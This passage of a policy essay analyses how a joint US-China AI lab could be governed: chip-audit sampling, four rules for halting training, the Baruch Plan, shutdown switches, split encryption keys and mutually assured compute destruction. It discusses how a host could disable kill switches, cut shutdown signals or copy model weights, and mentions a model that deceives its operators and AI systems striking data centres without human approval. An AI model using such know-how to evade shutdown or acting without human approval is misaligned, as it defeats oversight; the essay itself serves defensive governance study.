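Governments could test the 98.5% figure directly. They would get serial numbers and sales records from chipmakers and draw 200 chips at random, with each chip's chance of selection proportional to its computing power. Inspectors would try to see every chip drawn. If they found all 200, they could be 95% confident that less than 1.5% of the recorded compute was missing. If 3% were missing, they would fail to find about six chips on average, and their chance of finding all 200 would be 0.2%.

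American officials could start by checking chips in the United States and allied countries, before any agreement with China. A later trial could include Chinese sites. Owners would have to keep broken chips or prove that they had destroyed them. Inspectors would also need to count chips separately at Chinese factories, because a random sample from sales records would miss any chip that was never recorded.

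Governments should also find out how small a project their spies can detect. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without another state's cooperation. To test those methods, an agency could hide working clusters of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips in its own country and record how long analysts took to find them using only the kinds of evidence they could collect abroad. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 290 days for a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run, so a search that usually took a year would be too slow to find the cluster before the run finished.

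## Who could stop the work, and could one partner seize it?

Suppose inspectors find that the lab's next model deceives its operators, and both governments believe them. Someone still has to stop the training run and keep it stopped, even if the host wants to continue.

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for an American project includes a group that would write detailed responses in advance to the discovery of an unacceptable risk, the theft of weights, threats of military action and power grabs inside the project. A single government can order its staff to follow these plans, but a joint lab also needs a rule for when the partners disagree.

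### Four rules for a halt

The lab could let either partner stop the work, require both to agree to stop it, require both to approve each new stage before work continues, or leave the decision to a neutral panel. The first and third rules each give both partners a veto over continuing, but if a government says nothing, the work continues under the first and stops under the third.

The table uses invented figures to compare them. Each government fails to decide in time on one model in ten. When it does decide, it objects to 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The panel has three members who judge equally well, always vote and decide by majority.

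| Rule | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either partner may stop | 92% | 17% | False alarms |
| Both must agree to stop | 52% | 1% | One partner blocks the halt |
| Both must agree to continue | 97% | 34% | Deadlock |
| A neutral panel decides | 90% | 3% | Pressure on the panel |

If either partner can stop the work, the chance of at least one needless halt over ten safe models would be 85%. Some false alarms would be deliberate. A government with a covert project could freeze the lab while that project caught up, and one that wanted lower tariffs could demand them in exchange for lifting a halt.

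If a halt required both partners to agree, the partner at fault could block it. For example, if Chinese staff suspected American engineers of hiding a weakness in the Chinese version, Washington could refuse to stop the work.

Requiring both partners to agree before work continues catches the largest share of dangerous models, but it also stops a third of the safe ones, often because a government has not decided. An election or a dispute over Taiwan could leave the lab idle for months, and the more impatient partner might restart the work at home.

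The panel does best in the table because it is assumed to be neutral. If one government could make a single member always vote to continue, the panel would halt 64% of dangerous models instead of 90%. The panel would also need the host to obey its rulings.

A combination might work better, in which either partner could order a 30-day halt a few times a year and the panel would then decide whether to extend it. Engineers can resume a training run from the last saved weights, so a false alarm would leave the chips idle for a month without destroying the model. But both governments would have to accept a ruling against them, which the great powers refused to do in 1946.

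### Baruch's demand

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for atomic energy to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed. His speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), also proposed adding penalties, fixed in advance, for offences that included seizing one of the authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, even one against itself. Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations.

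He gave speed as his reason, telling the commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months.

Soviet leaders expected to lose any vote they could not veto. In *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the historian Nic Lewis explains that they believed the United States had an unfair advantage in the Security Council. The commission's vote that December supported their fear. Ten members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect. A panel for a joint AI lab would have the same problem if most of its members came from American allies, even if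 those members were fair.

The two sides also disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Baruch offered to dispose of American bombs once a system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks before setting up controls. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and plants to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb at the time, and Gromyko's plan would have had the United States destroy its stock before anyone could check for such work.

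The American plan divided the change into stages, which might have reduced the risk to each side. But under the terms reported in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the UN commission would decide when each stage was complete, and the Americans had ten votes on it.

The Soviet position did shift a little. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. A better compromise might still have failed, because in August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center, Gromyko was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American bombs either. The disputes over the veto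 and the order of disarmament were real, but they may also have suited two governments that meant to keep their weapons.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) drew lessons from this period for later technologies. According to Summerscales, they concluded that nations put their own security ahead of cooperation and that secrecy can add to mistrust.

In a joint lab, China would want American chips and models before it opened its data centres, and the United States would want to inspect the data centres first. They could exchange access in small steps. If each side handed over its share in 20 equal parts, a partner that broke off after receiving one would gain only a twentieth of the total. This could work for chips, which engineers can move rack by rack, but not for a single model's weights, because an incomplete set is of little use. The partners could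 instead begin with older models and share newer ones as inspections succeeded.

### If the host takes the building

A government that broke with its partner could send soldiers into the lab, expel the foreign staff and keep the computers running. Baruch proposed spreading dangerous atomic plants around the world so that no country could seize them all. The allied project that Forethought proposes would likewise keep only half its data centres in the United States.

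Spreading out the sites limits how much computing power a host could seize, but the amount could still be large. If the lab had five million H100-equivalents and the host seized half of them, the host could complete a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP training run in 12 days. In Baruch's example, a country that seized the atomic plants would have had a bomb after a year, so other countries would have had much longer to respond.

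Forethought would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to switches that shut down the data centres. The switches are meant to stop the United States from taking full control once the project has built AGI.

Having nine switches also makes an unwanted shutdown more likely. If each switch had a 1% chance a year of being triggered by error, hacking or a leader's bad judgement, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be 9% a year and 60% over a decade. Requiring two countries to act together would remove most of that risk, but a country that discovered a seizure would have to persuade an ally before it could respond.

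A host could also cut the cable that carries the shutdown signal. Engineers can counter this by designing chips that stop unless they keep receiving a fresh code, so cutting the cable would stop them too. But the host would still have physical control of the chips, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that it might secretly disable the mechanism before breaking the agreement. Even a working switch would not erase copies of the model that somebody had already taken away.

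### Keys and running models

Forethought wants to protect those copies by encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, if this is technically feasible. Nobody could open them unless six of the nine founders agreed.

Cryptographers know how to divide a key in this way. In a simple version with two keyholders, the secret is the number 7, and a computer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives one keyholder the point (1, 10) and the other the point (2, 13). The two points together determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, 7. One point alone doesn't reveal the secret, because lines through it cross the axis at every height. A scheme that needs any six of nine keyholders uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real schemes use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock.

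With only two partners, both would have to supply a key to open the model, so either could permanently lock the other out. A third key held by a neutral country would break the deadlock if any two keys could open the model. But one partner could then use offers or threats to get that country to open the model without the other's consent.

Encryption keys protect weights on a disk much better than weights in use, because computers must decrypt the weights to run the model. A busy model may keep decrypted weights on thousands of chips around the clock, and a host that controls those chips can try to read the weights. Confidential computing makes this harder but not impossible. Computing directly on encrypted weights is possible in principle, but far too slow for a frontier model.

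The switches and keys are more useful together. An AI chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so if a partner could cut the power as soldiers entered, the host would be left with only encrypted disks. This would help against a sudden raid, but not against a host that had been copying the weights for months.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would give data centres connections so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage drives. Making a one-terabyte model take 20 years to send would mean limiting the connection to about 13,000 bits a second, enough for roughly 800 tokens of text a second. A research site could manage with that, but not one serving millions of customers. The guards would also offer little protection if they worked for the government that wanted to copy the weights.

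A partner might also leave legally. Friedman recommends withdrawal periods for any agreement on AI, which would give the other side time to react. Six months' notice could let the lab change its passwords and move its chips, but the departing partner would keep any national version it had received, and its scientists would take home what they knew.

### Iran's tenth of a uranium plant

A partner without the building or the technology may find that its shares are worth little. Eurodif, founded in 1973, enriched uranium in France for its partners, which included Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, and in return Iran could buy 10% of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. According to a report quoted in the Federation of American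 Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran owned 40% of a company called Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect stake was 10%.

The plant opened in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. Iran then cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. Iran demanded its loan back, and French companies demanded compensation. In *Société Eurodif and Others*, French courts had to decide whether companies could seize the loan repayments owed to Iran.

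The two sides settled only at the end of 1991, when Iran recovered $1.6 billion, including interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was still an indirect shareholder in Eurodif, but it never received any enriched uranium from the company.

Iran has used Eurodif to argue that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it must enrich uranium at home. That account leaves out Iran's own cancellation, but Iran did depend on France. Eurodif operated under French law, and France kept the enrichment technology from its partners. France therefore protected its secrets better than Urenco, which let Khan near its centrifuges, but Iran could not run the plant, copy it or judge how well France was managing it.

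If the Chinese government were shut out of a lab in Nevada, it could not wait 12 years for a refund. It would therefore have reason to copy each model secretly in advance, and American officials who suspected this would have reason to tighten access. Joint training would give China more of the technology than Iran had, so China would be less vulnerable as a partner and would also find it easier to leave.

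### Destroying each other's compute

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the United States and China each cut off the other's new computing power. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests combining two methods. Each country's new chips would need regular codes from the other country to keep working. The United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, so that each could destroy or seize the other's data centres without attacking its home territory.

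The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction. It covers data centres built after the deal, so if the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they started with. Kokotajlo considers it a last resort against something like a secret attempt to build superintelligence.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that this is only half a deal. The plan covers watching and destroying computers in detail, but it has no procedure for deciding what governments should allow. The critique asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", referring to an episode in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators approve, American regulators are alarmed, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to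 a joint ban.

A co-author of the scenario replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argued that even without one, openness and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that countries could handle smaller disputes with tariffs and other ordinary pressure.

The critic is not satisfied, because leaders would have to put their economies at a rival's mercy before knowing how disagreements would be settled. A rival that depended less on AI might destroy everyone's data centres to gain an advantage. Nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can detect a missile launch, whereas warnings of dangerous AI would come from experts who often disagree. The critic doubts that the lack of a procedure for settling disagreements is an oversight, since Beijing would probably reject any tie-breaking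 rule that suited Washington.

That last point is probably right for a decision that might determine who dominates the world, but it is too pessimistic for small disputes, where each side can expect to win some cases and lose others.

The threat may also be weak, because a government that punished a cheat would lose its own new data centres. Suppose a rival's secret project would do China 10 units of harm if it succeeded, and losing China's data centres would do 1 unit. China would gain on average by carrying out the threat if it put the project's chance of success above 10%. If the Chinese economy came to depend on AI so heavily that losing the data centres did 5 units of harm, that chance would have to exceed 50%. If destruction also worked only half the time, because American engineers might already have copied the weights elsewhere, even a project certain to succeed would barely justify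 carrying out the threat.

Forethought considers this reluctance the plan's most worrying problem. Fear of retaliation discourages the first strike in nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage the punishment. Forethought also calculates that China would fare worse than the United States. Under the scenario, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, but 80% of the chips in protected storage would be American and 8% Chinese.

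There would also be little time to respond. The plan lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought estimates that an intelligence explosion that would take a year at the start of the plan would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. It suggests that one remedy could be to let highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. That would contradict the commitment on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. Friedman adds that data centres exposed in this way could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

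Forethought prefers a plan that stops data-centre construction but allows slow progress in algorithms, which would leave less to destroy. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also accepts that governments might fail to act against a violator. In that case, he says, they would at least have had several years of slower development, and would probably have judged the danger to be modest.

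Switching off a shared lab would deprive both partners of it at once, so no separate act of retaliation would be needed. The United States would still lose less, because it has far more compute elsewhere.

### Explaining the warning away

All of these arrangements depend on leaders recognising a serious warning, which they may do less readily when a halt would be expensive or embarrassing. An expert can call an alarming test unrealistic, a minister can ask for more data, and both may sincerely believe they are being careful. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous even with all the evidence in front of them.

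A partner with the power to withhold consent can still give it under pressure, as Morton Thiokol did before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The company made the shuttle's booster rockets, and the evening before, its engineers advised against launching in the cold because rubber seals might fail. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company came under pressure to prove that the launch was unsafe. Its managers overruled the engineers and signed the approval. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board.

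The partners could make it harder to invent excuses by writing down, before training begins, which results will stop the work. If a model produced one of those results, the work would stop automatically, and both governments would have to publish their reasons before restarting it. They could still invent reasons, but scientists in other countries could challenge them.

### Drills and a real halt

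Some of this is easy to test. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments and companies during an AI crisis. American and Chinese officials could play similar games under each of the four stopping rules, and only the organisers would know which warnings were true. About 20 true warnings under each rule would usually be enough to distinguish a 92% success rate from a 52% one.

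Engineers could test the switches more harshly by giving one team full control of a small data centre and a month to prepare. A second team would then send the shutdown signal. If the first team kept the model running or got its weights out, the partners could not rely on the switch to stop a host.

The partners could learn more from a small joint lab that trained useful models well below the frontier. If one government stopped a valuable training run there at the other's request, and the other later did the same in return, both would have some reason to expect future requests to be honored. If the host refused the first request, its partner would find out before handing over anything critical.
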